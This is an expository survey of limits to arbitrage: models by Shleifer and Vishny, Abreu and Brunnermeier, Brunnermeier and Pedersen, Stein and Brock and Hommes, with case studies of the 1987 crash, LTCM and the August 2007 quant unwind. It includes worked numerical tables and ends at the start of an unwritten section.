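Shleifer and Vishny's example, with dollar amounts multiplied by 100, uses V = $100, F₁ = $20, S₁ = $30, S₂ = $40 and a = 1.2. If arbitrageurs invest everything in period 1, the price is $90. If noise traders then become more pessimistic, the price falls. This shrinks arbitrageurs' funds, which lowers the price further, until it settles at $76.36 with $16.36 of funds left. The table repeats the calculation for other values of a and shows how many of every 100 units of the asset arbitrageurs hold. In period 1 they hold 22.2.

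| Clients' response to losses | Funds in period 2 | Units held in period 2 | Price in period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make up the loss | $20.00 | 25.0 | $80.00 |
| Do nothing (a = 1) | $17.14 | 22.2 | $77.14 |
| Withdraw a little (a = 1.2) | $16.36 | 21.4 | $76.36 |
| Withdraw as much again (a = 2) | $12.00 | 16.7 | $72.00 |
| Withdraw twice as much again (a = 3) | 0 | 0 | $60.00 |

When a is above 1, arbitrageurs sell an asset they know is cheap when it is cheapest. Buying at $90 would return 11% and buying at $76.36 would return 31%, but they have less money for the better trade. Their selling also makes the market fragile. Each extra dollar of pessimism lowers the price in period 2 by $1.36 when a is 1.2, and by $1.80 when a is 2.

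Arbitrageurs can anticipate this and hold back some cash. In the original example, they invest everything only if the chance of deeper pessimism is below about 35%. If it is 50%, they invest $17.43 and keep the rest in case a better opportunity comes. The price is then $87.43 in period 1, lower than if they had invested everything, and $77.66 in period 2 if pessimism deepens. Shleifer and Vishny assume that arbitrageurs care only about average profit, so they keep cash because it raises that average, not because they fear risk.

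This is consistent with Friedman's claim about averages. The arbitrageurs make money on average and generally move prices towards value, but they are least effective when prices are furthest from value. Shleifer and Vishny also could not show that nervous clients make markets less efficient overall. If prices recover gradually, clients who chase good results give arbitrageurs more money after the first gains, which speeds up the recovery.

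The obvious objection is that arbitrageurs should arrange their funding so that this can't happen. They might make clients wait before withdrawing, or spread their money over strategies that don't all lose at once, or rely on rivals with spare cash to step in. Shleifer and Vishny reply that clients dislike being stuck with a bad manager. In 1993, closed-end funds, whose investors can never withdraw, held about $20 billion of American shares, compared with $617 billion in ordinary mutual funds. Rivals who understand the market have usually made the same bet already, and lenders tend to demand their money even before clients do. (Demands of that kind were central to the collapse of the fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998.)

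In *Limits of Limits of Arbitrage*, Hombert and Thesmar modelled arbitrageurs who choose their funding in advance. Some can always raise money, even when outsiders know little about their opportunities, while others can raise it only when information is good. Funds with stable funding should therefore recover more strongly after a bad period. This weakens Shleifer and Vishny's result but doesn't remove it, because part of the industry can still lose access to funding.

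The human part of this model is the client who loses faith, so replacing the arbitrageur with a program changes nothing if people can still withdraw the money it trades or switch it off after a run of losses. Clients may understand a program's strategy less well than a manager's. The lender's demand for repayment doesn't depend on anyone's feelings, because a loan contract sets it out in advance. A program would need patient owners and no debt to avoid both client withdrawals and lenders' demands.

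### Waiting for the others to sell

The arbitrageurs described so far have been either too averse to risk or too short of money to correct the price. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) models arbitrageurs who don't mind risk, can wait indefinitely, and together have enough money to bring the price back to fundamental value at once. They still don't do it, because no single arbitrageur can move the price enough and none of them knows when the others will act. Abreu and Brunnermeier had called this problem "synchronization risk" in a 2002 paper, which Sakawa and Watanabe (2009), in *A Sufficient Condition for Synchronization Risk and Delayed Arbitrage*, identify as the basis of the later model.

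The model begins with good news, such as a new technology. A share price grows at a rate g, faster than the interest rate r, and at first the growth is justified. At a random moment, fundamental value starts growing more slowly than g, but overconfident investors keep the price growing at g, so the bubble makes up a rising fraction B of the price. Arbitrageurs notice this one after another over a period of length w, and none of them knows whether they noticed early or late. The price drops to fundamental value once a share k of them have sold, because the other investors can't absorb any more sales, or once the bubble reaches a maximum size.

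When should someone who has noticed sell? Waiting a little longer earns the extra growth, g − r, but risks losing the fraction B if the crash comes first. If h is the chance of a crash per unit of time, the best moment to sell is when

hB = g − r.

Levin (2006), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, a set of lecture notes on the model, derives what happens when everybody follows this rule. If the chance per year that value stops keeping up is d, arbitrageurs burst the bubble when

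B = (g − r)(1 − e⁻ᵈᵏʷ)/d.

For small d this is roughly (g − r)kw. Bubbles grow larger when prices rise faster, when more people have to sell to end them, and when awareness spreads more slowly.

Suppose the price outgrows fundamental value by 30% a year, d is 10%, and half the arbitrageurs must sell to cause a crash. If awareness takes four years to spread, half of them know about the bubble after two years. Each waits more than seven months after noticing, and the crash comes when the bubble makes up 54% of the price. Just before selling, a trader faces a 4.6% chance of a crash in the next month. The expected loss is about 2.5% of the price, the same as the gain from another month of growth.

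| Time for all arbitrageurs to notice | Half have noticed after | Each waits a further | Bubble's share of the price at the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 10 days | 15% |
| 4 years | 2 years | 7 months | 54% |
| 10 years | 5 years | until the maximum is near | the maximum |

In the last row, arbitrageurs never cause the crash, which comes only when the bubble has reached its maximum size.

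The bubble can last because arbitrageurs don't all know when it began. If they did, they would all plan to sell just before the latest date it could end, then just before each other, and so on back to the start. As Levin explains, everyone has noticed the bubble by the end of the period w, but it takes a second such period for everyone to know that everyone has noticed, and a third for everyone to know that. Each further level of knowledge takes another period, so the bubble never becomes common knowledge.

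Public news that reveals little about a company may still cause a crash if arbitrageurs all see it at the same time and expect each other to sell. A modest fall in the price can also coordinate selling in this way, but private knowledge can't. Abreu and Brunnermeier use this to explain why markets sometimes react violently to minor announcements.

The model's weakest assumption is that the price keeps growing at the same rate, however many arbitrageurs have sold, until the share k is reached and it collapses. In a real order book, early selling affects prices and volumes, so the other arbitrageurs could estimate how many had already sold. The waiting times in the table would then probably be shorter. The model also needs limits on short selling, because otherwise a few arbitrageurs could sell enough to cause the collapse themselves.

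Human error comes from the overconfident investors who hold the price up. The arbitrageurs' delay does not depend on fear, impatience or worried clients, so a program that maximised profit would wait for the same reason. However, w might differ for programs. If programs with the same data noticed a bubble within days of each other, the formula gives only a tiny bubble. If their data or methods differed, being machines would not make them notice it any closer together.

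### What hedge funds did in the technology bubble

Internet and other technology shares rose enormously in the late 1990s and collapsed from March 2000. Abreu and Brunnermeier describe what happened to two of the best-known hedge funds (lightly regulated funds for wealthy investors). Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's Quantum Fund, knew the shares were overpriced but thought there was still time before they fell. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said. He resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses. The Tiger Fund refused to buy the shares and closed because its returns could not match those of funds that had bought them.

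In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004), Brunnermeier and Nagel looked for a wider pattern in the shareholdings that large American investors must report every quarter. Technology shares made up a larger proportion of hedge funds' holdings than of the market as a whole, so the funds were not betting against the bubble. Their exposure relative to the market peaked about six months before prices did. They also tended to cut their holdings of particular shares before those shares fell, and so avoided much of the crash. This timing suggests that they did not simply share the general enthusiasm for technology shares.

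The filings list only shares that a fund owns, so a fund could have been betting against technology stocks through unlisted short sales. Brunnermeier and Nagel checked the funds' returns and found no sign of large hidden bets. Griffin, Harris, Shu and Topaloglu later studied a broader set of investors in *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011). They found that institutions bought more than individuals as prices rose, and that hedge funds bought most aggressively. In March 2000 institutions sold together while individuals kept buying, which fits Abreu and Brunnermeier's account of a crash.

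In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006), Pástor and Veronesi questioned whether Nasdaq shares were overpriced at all. Uncertainty about a young company's growth raises the value of its shares, because the gains if it succeeds are so large. They calculated that a plausible amount of uncertainty could justify the prices of the time. If so, hedge funds were holding reasonable investments and sold when the outlook changed. The funds' good timing counts against this explanation but does not rule it out.

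Even if there was a bubble, the holdings don't show why the funds rode it. They may have been waiting for one another to sell, or buying ahead of trend followers. They may also have concluded from Tiger's experience that their clients would leave if they stayed out, in which case the clients' impatience kept the bubble going.

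## Crowded trades and automated selling, 1987 to 2009

In the technology bubble, hedge fund managers chose when to sell. In October 1987 much of the selling followed a formula, and in 1998 and 2007 funds sold because they had borrowed heavily and could not absorb their losses. Each time, trades that normally keep related prices consistent helped spread the losses.

### October 1987

Pension funds and other large investors used the formula, known as portfolio insurance, to limit their losses. They moved from shares into cash as prices fell and back into shares as prices rose. A typical version required them to sell more than a fifth of their shares after a 10% fall in the market. This made them positive-feedback traders, whatever they thought the shares were worth. Most of them sold index futures in Chicago, which was quicker and cheaper than selling hundreds of different shares in New York.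 Index arbitrageurs then bought the futures, which had become cheap, and sold the shares.

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), chaired by Nicholas Brady, identified who had sold what. The market began to fall on Wednesday 14 October, after news of an unexpectedly large US trade deficit and a bill to remove tax advantages from company takeovers. By Friday's close it was down about 10%. Portfolio insurance covered at least $60 billion of shares, and after a fall of that size its formulas required sales of at least $12 billion, but the insured investors had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could work out that the remaining sales were coming, and some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices, much as the speculators in De Long and colleagues' model buy ahead of trend followers.

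On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell by 22.6%. Portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares, over 40% of futures volume excluding trades by the exchange's own market makers. They also sold nearly $2 billion of shares directly, and index arbitrageurs sold another $1.7 billion.

Some arbitrageurs were responding to a gap between share and futures prices that hardly existed. Many shares did not open for trading in the first hour, so the published index still used their Friday prices, and futures looked cheaper relative to shares than ever before. Arbitrageurs ordered sales of $250 million of shares at whatever price they could get, planning to buy futures afterwards. The shares then opened far lower, roughly in line with the futures. When the arbitrageurs realised this, they rushed to buy futures to complete their trades, and both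 markets rose for about an hour.

After about 2 p.m. the New York exchange's automated order system became too slow for arbitrage, and many arbitrageurs withdrew. This removed some of the selling pressure on shares, and the Dow recovered briefly. But the futures market had also lost some of its main buyers, and futures fell to 20 index points below the shares. The discount frightened off potential share buyers, and the Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter. On Tuesday the exchange barred brokers from using the system for index arbitrage on their own account, and futures fell by 27% between 10 a.m. and 12.15 p.m.

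Index arbitrage carried the selling from Chicago to New York, but it also supplied Chicago with buyers. The Task Force concluded that arbitrageurs passed on the selling pressure but did not start it, and that both markets went into "freefall" when arbitrage stopped linking them.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (1988) disputed the "cascade theory", in which portfolio insurance and index arbitrage feed each other and drive prices down. It argued that arbitrage only brought futures and share prices back into line after the general level of prices had changed. Ruder (1988), the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, testified that institutions' sales of shares were the largest direct cause of the fall at the opening on Monday 19 October 1987, and that panic selling and a lack of buyers caused most of the later decline.

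Some of the Task Force's own figures support the doubters. Portfolio insurers accounted for only about a seventh of the $41 billion or so that changed hands in the two markets on Monday, and London share prices had already fallen by 10% before New York opened. But the Chicago exchange suspended futures trading at 12.15 p.m. on Tuesday, and this provided a rough experiment. With most portfolio insurers unable to sell, the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. After futures trading resumed, it lost almost 100 points in half an hour. Companies were announcing plans to buy back their own shares at around the same time, which may explain some of the rise. The most plausible reading is that bad news started the fall and the formulas deepened it, though nobody has shown by how much. (Exchanges later adopted circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too far too fast.)

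### Long-Term Capital Management

Portfolio insurers had chosen to follow a rule for selling, but a fund that trades with borrowed money may be forced to sell. The best-known example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that specialised in convergence trades, mostly in bonds. It bought bonds that were cheap because they were risky or hard to sell, and sold short similar bonds that were safer or easier to sell. At the start of 1998 it had borrowed about $25 for every dollar of its own. Banks and other hedge funds had copied many of its trades.

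On 17 August 1998 Russia defaulted on some of its government bonds. Investors around the world moved their money into the safest assets, which widened the price gaps that arbitrage funds expected to close. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) reports that the arbitrage fund Long-Term Capital Management lost $550 million on 21 August alone. Fourteen banks took the fund over in September.

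*Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2009) describes how the fund had prepared for the danger. Lenders never finance a whole position, and the part that traders must pay from their own capital is called the margin. The fund estimated that in a severe crisis the margin on top-rated commercial mortgages would rise from 2% to 10%, so a dollar of capital that had supported $50 of these mortgages would support only $10. It therefore persuaded many of its lenders to fix its margins for several weeks. But it had no control over the loans of other firms that had copied its trades. Those firms faced higher margins, and when such firms have to sell, they lower the value of the assets they hold in common with the fund.

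### How a margin spiral works

Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model shows how a small loss can grow. Suppose a fund has $5,000 of capital and its lender requires a margin of $10 per unit on an asset that costs $100 per unit, so the fund can hold 500 units. As in the earlier examples, each unit it sells lowers the price by one cent, and all units sell at the resulting price.

Bad news lowers the price to $98. The fund loses $1,000, and its remaining $4,000 supports only 400 units, so the lender makes a margin call and the fund sells 100. This lowers the price to $97 and costs the fund another $500. The lender sees that the price has become more volatile and raises the margin to $12.50.

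| | Price | Fund's capital | Margin per unit | Units it can hold | Units it must sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100 | $5,000 | $10 | 500 | 0 |
| After the bad news | $98 | $4,000 | $10 | 400 | 100 |
| After the first sale, same margin | $97 | $3,500 | $10 | 350 | 50 |
| After the first sale, higher margin | $97 | $3,500 | $12.50 | 280 | 120 |

If the margin had stayed at $10, the second sale would have been half the size of the first, later sales would have kept shrinking, and the price would have settled at about $96.20. With the higher margin, the second sale is larger than the first. Brunnermeier and Pedersen call the effect of falling prices on the fund's capital a loss spiral and the effect of rising margins a margin spiral. Each spiral worsens the other, so their combined harm is greater than the sum of what each would do alone.

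Crowding can do the same without any increase in margins. If two identical funds hold the asset, both sell after the bad news, each loses from the other's sales, and the price settles at about $91. With three funds, the sales grow from one round to the next until all three are bankrupt. (This assumes that nobody else steps in to buy as the asset gets cheaper.)

Why would a lender raise margins just when the asset has become a bargain? In the model, lenders set the margin high enough to cover the trader's loss 99 times out of 100. Lenders who see only prices can't tell whether a fall reflects bad news or forced selling, and large price changes tend to follow large price changes. With the model's illustrative numbers, the margin is approximately

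23.3 + 0.7 × (size of the last price change).

Lenders who knew the asset's fundamental value would instead accept a smaller margin. If they knew it was worth $100 and the price had fallen to $97 only because of forced sales, they would expect a $3 recovery, which would make the loan safer. The spiral is therefore most likely in assets that are hard for lenders to value, which are also the ones where arbitrageurs are most useful.

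The market can also have two equilibrium prices. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's main example, an asset is worth 120 and speculators have capital of 900. The price can settle at 120, where margins are low enough for speculators to buy what others want to sell, or at about 94, where margins are too high for them to do so. If the speculators lose 150 on unrelated business, the price can no longer settle at 120. A small additional loss can therefore make the price drop suddenly.

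The events of 1987 fit this account. The margin on one S&P 500 futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000 that October, and some banks demanded larger margins from New York market makers. By the end of 19 October, thirteen of the market-making firms on the exchange floor had no money left to buy shares. Margins on the same futures contract also rose during the crises of 1990, 1998 and 2007. Lenders behaved as the model predicts, but these increases don't show how much of each fall in prices the higher margins caused.

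### Four days in August 2007

By 2007 many hedge funds used computer models to trade the shares of hundreds of companies at once, buying those that seemed cheap and selling short those that seemed expensive. They kept the two sides equal so that a rise or fall in the whole market would hardly affect them. In the second week of August 2007, several of the most consistently profitable of these funds suffered their worst losses ever. The press reported that they had lost between 5% and 30% so far that month.

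The funds kept their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Every day it bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better, in proportion to the difference. If the average share rose by 1%, for example, the strategy sold short a share that had risen by 3% and bought the same amount of one that had fallen by 1%. Such trading earns money when prices bounce back from temporary pressure, and it normally steadies the market by giving hurried sellers someone to sell to.

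The strategy's average return before trading costs fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.13% a day in the first eight months of 2007, while the money in hedge funds of this kind grew to more than $160 billion. Khandani and Lo reasoned that funds had borrowed more to keep their clients' returns up. By 2006 they would have needed leverage of nearly eight to one to match the strategy's 1998 return. At eight to one, $25 of capital supports $100 of purchases and $100 of short sales.

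| August 2007 | Strategy without extra leverage | Strategy with leverage of 8 to 1 | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

The leveraged strategy lost more than a quarter of its capital in three days. A fund that held its positions all week would have lost only 1.72% (the sum of the daily returns). A fund that halved its positions on Thursday night would have missed half of Friday's rebound and lost about 14%.

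Khandani and Lo's "unwind hypothesis" is that one or more large funds sold a portfolio of this kind in a hurry on 7 and 8 August, perhaps to meet margin calls on losses in mortgage investments. The sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and the purchases to close short positions raised the prices of shares that those funds had sold short. The other funds lost money and reduced their own positions to limit risk, which made the losses worse. Once the selling stopped, prices largely recovered.

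The rebound is the best evidence for this, because prices would have had no reason to return so quickly if the losses had reflected news about the companies. Further evidence is that the losses began on two days when the market as a whole was rising. The same pattern appears in *When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (Pedersen, 2009), which charts another strategy, one that bought cheap shares and recent winners, and compares its path with the one a model predicts when everyone sells at once.

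Still, Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records and described their hypotheses as tentative. In a follow-up paper (Khandani and Lo, 2011), they simulated more strategies and dated the start of the trouble earlier. They found signs of a burst of selling on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening until 1 p.m. They also suggested that market makers withdrew some of their capital starting on 8 August, which would have left fewer buyers when the funds needed them.

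The 1998 crisis had barely affected the same simulated strategy. Its largest one-day loss that August and September was 1.62%, and it gained 6.59% the next day. Khandani and Lo suggest three reasons why trouble in bonds spread to shares in 2007 but not in 1998: by 2007, more funds traded in both markets, more money followed the same share-trading strategies, and the funds had probably borrowed more.

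### Not knowing how many others are in the trade

Each fund in 2007 knew its own positions but could only guess how many others held them. Stein (2009), in *Sophisticated Investors and Market Efficiency*, built a model around this uncertainty. It does little harm in some trades, because traders can tell from the price when to stop. Once two linked prices have met, no profit is left, however many people made the trade. Stein calls other strategies "unanchored", because the trader has no independent estimate of value to compare the price with. For example, someone may buy a share because it has just risen, expecting that other investors have not fully responded to good news. But other traders buying for the same reason may have caused the rise.

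The running example can show the effect. Suppose good news raises a share's value from $100 to $110, but ordinary investors respond only halfway, so the price reaches $105. Arbitrageurs know from experience that such rises usually go half as far as they should. The gap, g, is $5, and each unit they buy raises the price by L, or one cent. They all buy at once. If each expects m arbitrageurs on average, including itself, the most profitable purchase is g/(L(m + 1)). When N of them actually turn up, the gap left is

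g(1 − N/(m + 1)).

If m is 4, each buys 100 units.

| Arbitrageurs who turn up | Price if they know the number | Price if they expect four | Price if each expects to be alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $107.50 | $106.00 | $107.50 |
| 4 | $109.00 | $109.00 | $115.00 |
| 10 | $109.55 | $115.00 | $130.00 |
| 15 | $109.69 | $120.00 | $142.50 |

The last column shows the blind traders of the first section, who make the obvious mistake of always assuming that m is 1. The arbitrageurs who expect four are not mistaken if four is the correct average. Each expects to earn $1 a unit and, over many trades, earns that on average. Yet when ten turn up, the price ends as far from value as it started, and when 15 turn up, it ends twice as far away. Friedman's argument does not imply that these traders would be driven out, because they are profitable.

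More arbitrage capital does not solve the problem, because the remaining gap depends on the actual number of traders relative to the expected number. If 50% fewer traders than usual turn up on some days and 50% more on others, the price stops short of $110 or overshoots it by about half the original gap, whether the usual number is 40 or 4,000. But when traders know the number, adding more of them always brings the price closer to $110.

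Stein's second concern is leverage. When a fund decides how much to borrow, it considers its own risk of a forced sale, but not the losses that its sale would impose on others with the same position. Funds may therefore borrow too much as a group even if each makes a sensible choice for itself, and Stein argues that capital rules could sometimes help.

Real traders are slightly better informed than those in the example. They can spread their purchases over time, watch trading volumes and ask their brokers how popular a position has become. Khandani and Lo expected any repeat of August 2007 to be milder, since everyone now had a better idea of how much money was in these strategies. This agrees with Stein's view that the danger comes more from not knowing how crowded a trade is than from the crowding itself.

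### Evidence that arbitrage does shrink mismatches

Crises are a biased sample of what arbitrageurs do, because the days when prices converge normally are rarely written about. To measure the more usual effect, McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 characteristics that academic papers had linked to later share returns, such as a low price relative to a company's assets. For each characteristic, they measured the return from buying the shares with high predicted returns and selling short those with low predicted returns.

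Returns were 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. A pattern that earned 10% a year in the original study would have earned 7.4% before publication and 4.2% after. The first drop is an upper limit on how much of the original result was luck, since the paper had not yet been published. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it.

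Returns shrank most for the patterns where they had originally been highest, and they remained higher in shares that were risky or hard to trade. Arbitrage should produce both results, so this is good evidence that arbitrage capital usually reduces mismatches. It is also consistent with Stein's model, in which prices can be nearly right when the usual number of traders take part and badly wrong when far more do.

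McLean and Pontiff also found that once a pattern had been published, its returns moved more closely with those of other published patterns, as would be expected if the same investors were trading many of them. Khandani and Lo's figures suggest that the smaller profits also lead funds to borrow more. Competition can therefore reduce mismatches in ordinary times while leaving the traders who correct them more exposed to one another.

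In 1987 investors followed similar formulas, and in 2007 funds held similar shares and had similar limits on their losses. In both cases, one seller's effect on the price was enough to make the others sell, and this didn't require programs that learn or communicate.

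## Simulated markets of adapting traders, 1994 to 2021

Most of the models so far describe markets in equilibrium, where traders have already learned how prices behave and have no reason to change their methods. Hommes (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agent Models*, explains that the usual arbitrage argument for efficient markets rests on the same assumption. A market may end up in equilibrium, but the argument does not cover how long that takes or what prices do in the meantime. The physicist J. Doyne Farmer argued in *Market force, ecology and evolution* that a changing market never has enough time to become perfectly efficient.

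Equations for traders who are still learning are usually too hard to solve, so economists began to simulate such traders. Researchers connected with the Santa Fe Institute published an early artificial stock market in 1994. According to the review *Agent-based Models of Financial Markets*, each trader in this kind of market has a set of simple rules, some based on price trends and others on fundamental value. Trend rules often survived, although Friedman's argument implies that they should have died out.

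### A correct rule that costs money

Brock and Hommes (1998), in *Heterogeneous beliefs and routes to chaos in a simple asset pricing model*, reduced this kind of market to a few equations. Hommes and Wagener (2008), in *Complex Evolutionary Systems in Behavioral Finance*, work through the simplest version, in which traders choose between two ways of forecasting a price. Fundamentalists predict that it will return to fundamental value, and pay a cost C each period for their research. Trend followers predict, for free, that any mismatch will grow by a factor g. After each period, traders compare the latest profits of the two rules, U₁ and U₂. The share of traders who then use rule 1 is

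exp(βU₁)/(exp(βU₁) + exp(βU₂)),

where exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. Brock and Hommes call β the intensity of choice. If it is zero, traders ignore profits and split evenly between the rules. If one rule has earned $1 more than the other, it attracts 73% of traders when β is 1 and 95% when β is 3. As β grows without limit, everyone picks the rule that did better last time.

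The price depends on the average forecast. If the price differs from fundamental value by x and a share n of traders follow the trend, the next mismatch is ngx/(1 + r), where g is how strongly they extrapolate the trend and r is the interest rate. Hommes and Wagener set g at 1.2, r at 10% and the cost of research, C, at $1. When the price equals fundamental value, neither rule makes a trading profit, so fundamentalists are $1 behind because they pay for research, and most traders prefer the trend rule. A small mismatch grows if trend followers make up more than 1.1/1.2 of the market, or about 92%. This happens once β, which measures how readily traders switch to the more profitable rule, passes about 2.4.

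| β | Trend followers when the price is right | Change in a small mismatch each period | Price in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −45% | Fundamental value |
| 2 | 88% | −4% | Fundamental value |
| 3 | 95% | +4% | Constant, but above or below value |
| 3.6 | 97% | +6% | Cycles above or below value |

At still higher β, the price becomes chaotic, meaning it never repeats its path and a tiny difference at the start eventually leads to a completely different path. With a little random noise, the price also jumps between periods above and below value.

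The mismatch stops growing because correcting it becomes profitable. A short seller of an overpriced asset earns 10% interest on the excess in the price, while the excess grows by at most 9% a period (1.2/1.1 is about 1.09). Fundamentalists also sell more when the mismatch is larger, so their profit rises with its square and eventually covers the $1 cost. If traders switch slowly, the price settles where the two rules are in balance. If they switch quickly, so many become fundamentalists at once that the price falls back towards value, which makes their research worthless again, and they abandon it. The cost of information leaves a constant mismatch in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, but here it can keep the price moving indefinitely.

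Better research would not necessarily make prices steadier. In an earlier model by Brock and Hommes, which Hommes also explains, farmers can buy a perfect forecast of next season's price or assume for free that the last price will recur. When prices are steady, both forecasts are the same, so most farmers use the free one. Prices then become unsteady if supply responds more strongly to price than demand does and farmers switch between forecasts quickly enough.

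Friedman's losing speculators survive in these models because traders judge a rule by its recent profit. Hommes and Wagener simulated a version with four rules and no research costs, in which trend following makes money while a bubble grows and loses heavily when it bursts. Traders return to the trend rule whenever it has just done well, even though someone who always followed it would get poorer over time and someone who always used the fundamental rule would get richer. Brock and Hommes found that longer memories do not solve the problem in the two-rule version. But the instability depends on strong extrapolation. If g is less than 1 + r, the price always returns to value, however fast traders switch.

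Some real investors seem to chase recent returns. Hommes and Wagener cite a study of customers of the fund company Vanguard, in which new members of retirement plans put 58% of their money into shares in 1992 and 74% in 2000. By 2002, after share prices had fallen, the figure was 54%.

### Trading strategies as species

Farmer compared the money invested in a strategy to the population of a species. Strategies profit from the mispricings that other strategies create, and a strategy that grows too large runs short of mispricings to exploit. *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) tested this idea in a simulated market with one share, one bond and three strategies. Value investors estimate what the share is worth from its past dividends, and can hold positions worth up to eight times their capital. Trend followers buy after the price rises and sell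 after it falls. Noise traders trade mostly at random, but lean slightly towards value.

Scholl and colleagues first measured each strategy's return while holding its share of total wealth fixed. All three strategies earned about 2% a year when noise traders had 43% of the wealth, value investors 34% and trend followers 23%. The table shows how returns change, in hundredths of a percentage point, when a strategy's share rises by one percentage point near these levels.

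| Effect on the return of | More noise traders | More value investors | More trend followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders | −0.9 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| Value investors | +26.6 | −10.6 | +22.4 |
| Trend followers | +11.1 | +15.2 | −19.3 |

Every strategy does worse as it becomes more crowded, and trend followers do worst. Every strategy also benefits when another grows, because too much of one strategy creates mismatches that the other two can exploit. But these effects depend on how wealth is divided among the strategies. When value investors hold 55% of the wealth, more trend followers reduce value investors' returns, while more value investors still raise trend followers' returns. In Farmer's terms, trend followers are then predators and value investors their prey.

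When strategies could reinvest their profits, the market drifted towards the point of equal returns, but extremely slowly. After 200 simulated years, the wealth shares often differed from it by more than 20%. The main reason is luck. Investors often measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its standard deviation. Under simple assumptions, the number of years needed to show that one strategy really has a higher ratio than another is roughly

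(2/difference in Sharpe ratio)².

It would take 400 years to show that a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.6 is better than one with a ratio of 0.5. This is a serious problem for Friedman's claim that competition removes bad speculators, at least for ordinary investment funds. It matters less for a firm that makes thousands of small trades a day and earns very steady profits, because an advantage of 2 in the Sharpe ratio would show up within a year.

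Scholl and colleagues then examined one 200-year run. The wealth of the three strategies accounted for 79% of the variation in volatility and 33% of the variation in the gap between price and fundamental value. Volatility and the price gap were both higher when trend followers were richer and lower when value investors were richer. The worst bursts of volatility came when value investors had suddenly lost money while trend followers were still rich. The overall effect of trend followers is less clear, because near equilibrium they also increase value investors' profits.

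The simulated market could also look efficient by one measure and inefficient by another. When trend followers had about 40% of the wealth, yesterday's price change no longer helped predict today's. But pricing errors were generally larger when trend followers had more money.

These percentages come from an equation fitted to the same run it was meant to explain, and Scholl and colleagues call their model a toy model. A real test would need records of who traded with whom, which regulators may be able to obtain but most researchers cannot.

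### Careful funds with borrowed money

*Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2009) models a market without trend followers. It contains noise traders and ten funds that buy an asset only when it is priced below its value, and buy more as the price falls. The funds can borrow from a bank up to a maximum leverage. Clients move their money according to the funds' recent results, as in Shleifer and Vishny's model.

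If the funds cannot borrow, they make prices slightly less volatile, and price changes stay close to a normal distribution. If they can hold assets worth ten times their capital, most price changes become smaller but very large falls become much more common, a pattern known as fat tails. In the simulation, the chance of a fall larger than R is roughly proportional to R^(−γ), so a lower γ means more extreme falls. γ drops to about 3 when maximum leverage is 7.5, and to about 2.5 when it is 10. With a γ of 3, a fall twice as large is eight times as rare, whereas with 2.5 it is less than six times as rare. Studies of American shares find a γ of around 3.

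A fund below its leverage limit buys when the price falls, which steadies the market, but a fund at its limit has to sell. The next table shows how a 1% fall in price affects a fund at its limit with $1,000 of capital.

| Maximum leverage | Holding before the fall | Capital after the fall | Holding after the fall | Holding the bank allows | Forced sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $990 | $990 | $990 | 0 |
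| 2 | $2,000 | $980 | $1,980 | $1,960 | $20 |
| 10 | $10,000 | $900 | $9,900 | $9,000 | $900 |

Multiplying leverage by five therefore multiplies the forced sale by 45, and when several funds are at the limit, their sales can start a spiral like those of 1998 and 2007. Crashes in the simulation usually came just after an unremarkable change in noise traders' demand, so they did not need a large shock. In one run with a maximum leverage of 20, two crashes each wiped out every fund except the two most cautious.

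Competition makes such crashes more likely. Thurner and colleagues gave nine funds a maximum leverage of 3 and varied the limit of the tenth. The tenth fund earned more when it could borrow more, so it attracted more clients. In quiet times money moves to the most aggressive funds, and average leverage rises until a crash removes them. All these funds buy below value, as Friedman said profitable speculators do, but the funds that profit and grow most in quiet times are also the most likely to be forced to sell when prices are lowest.

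Sensible precautions by banks could make things worse, as in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's margin spiral. When every bank reduced its leverage limits after volatility rose, more funds defaulted than under fixed limits, at least when maximum leverage was between 7 and 15. The result depends on forced sales. Thurner and colleagues point out that the feedback would disappear if funds never sold into a falling market and bankrupt funds handed their assets to banks that kept them.

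A recent simulation with a limit order book, *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026), supports only half of the claim in the 2009 paper's title. When traders paid little attention to fundamental value, raising leverage from zero to the highest setting reduced the tail exponent from 6.5 to 2.3, meaning that extreme price changes became much more common. But leverage had almost no effect on clustered volatility, the tendency of large price changes to follow other large ones. Clustering roughly doubled when traders paid less attention to fundamental value, even without borrowing.

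### Learning that never settles

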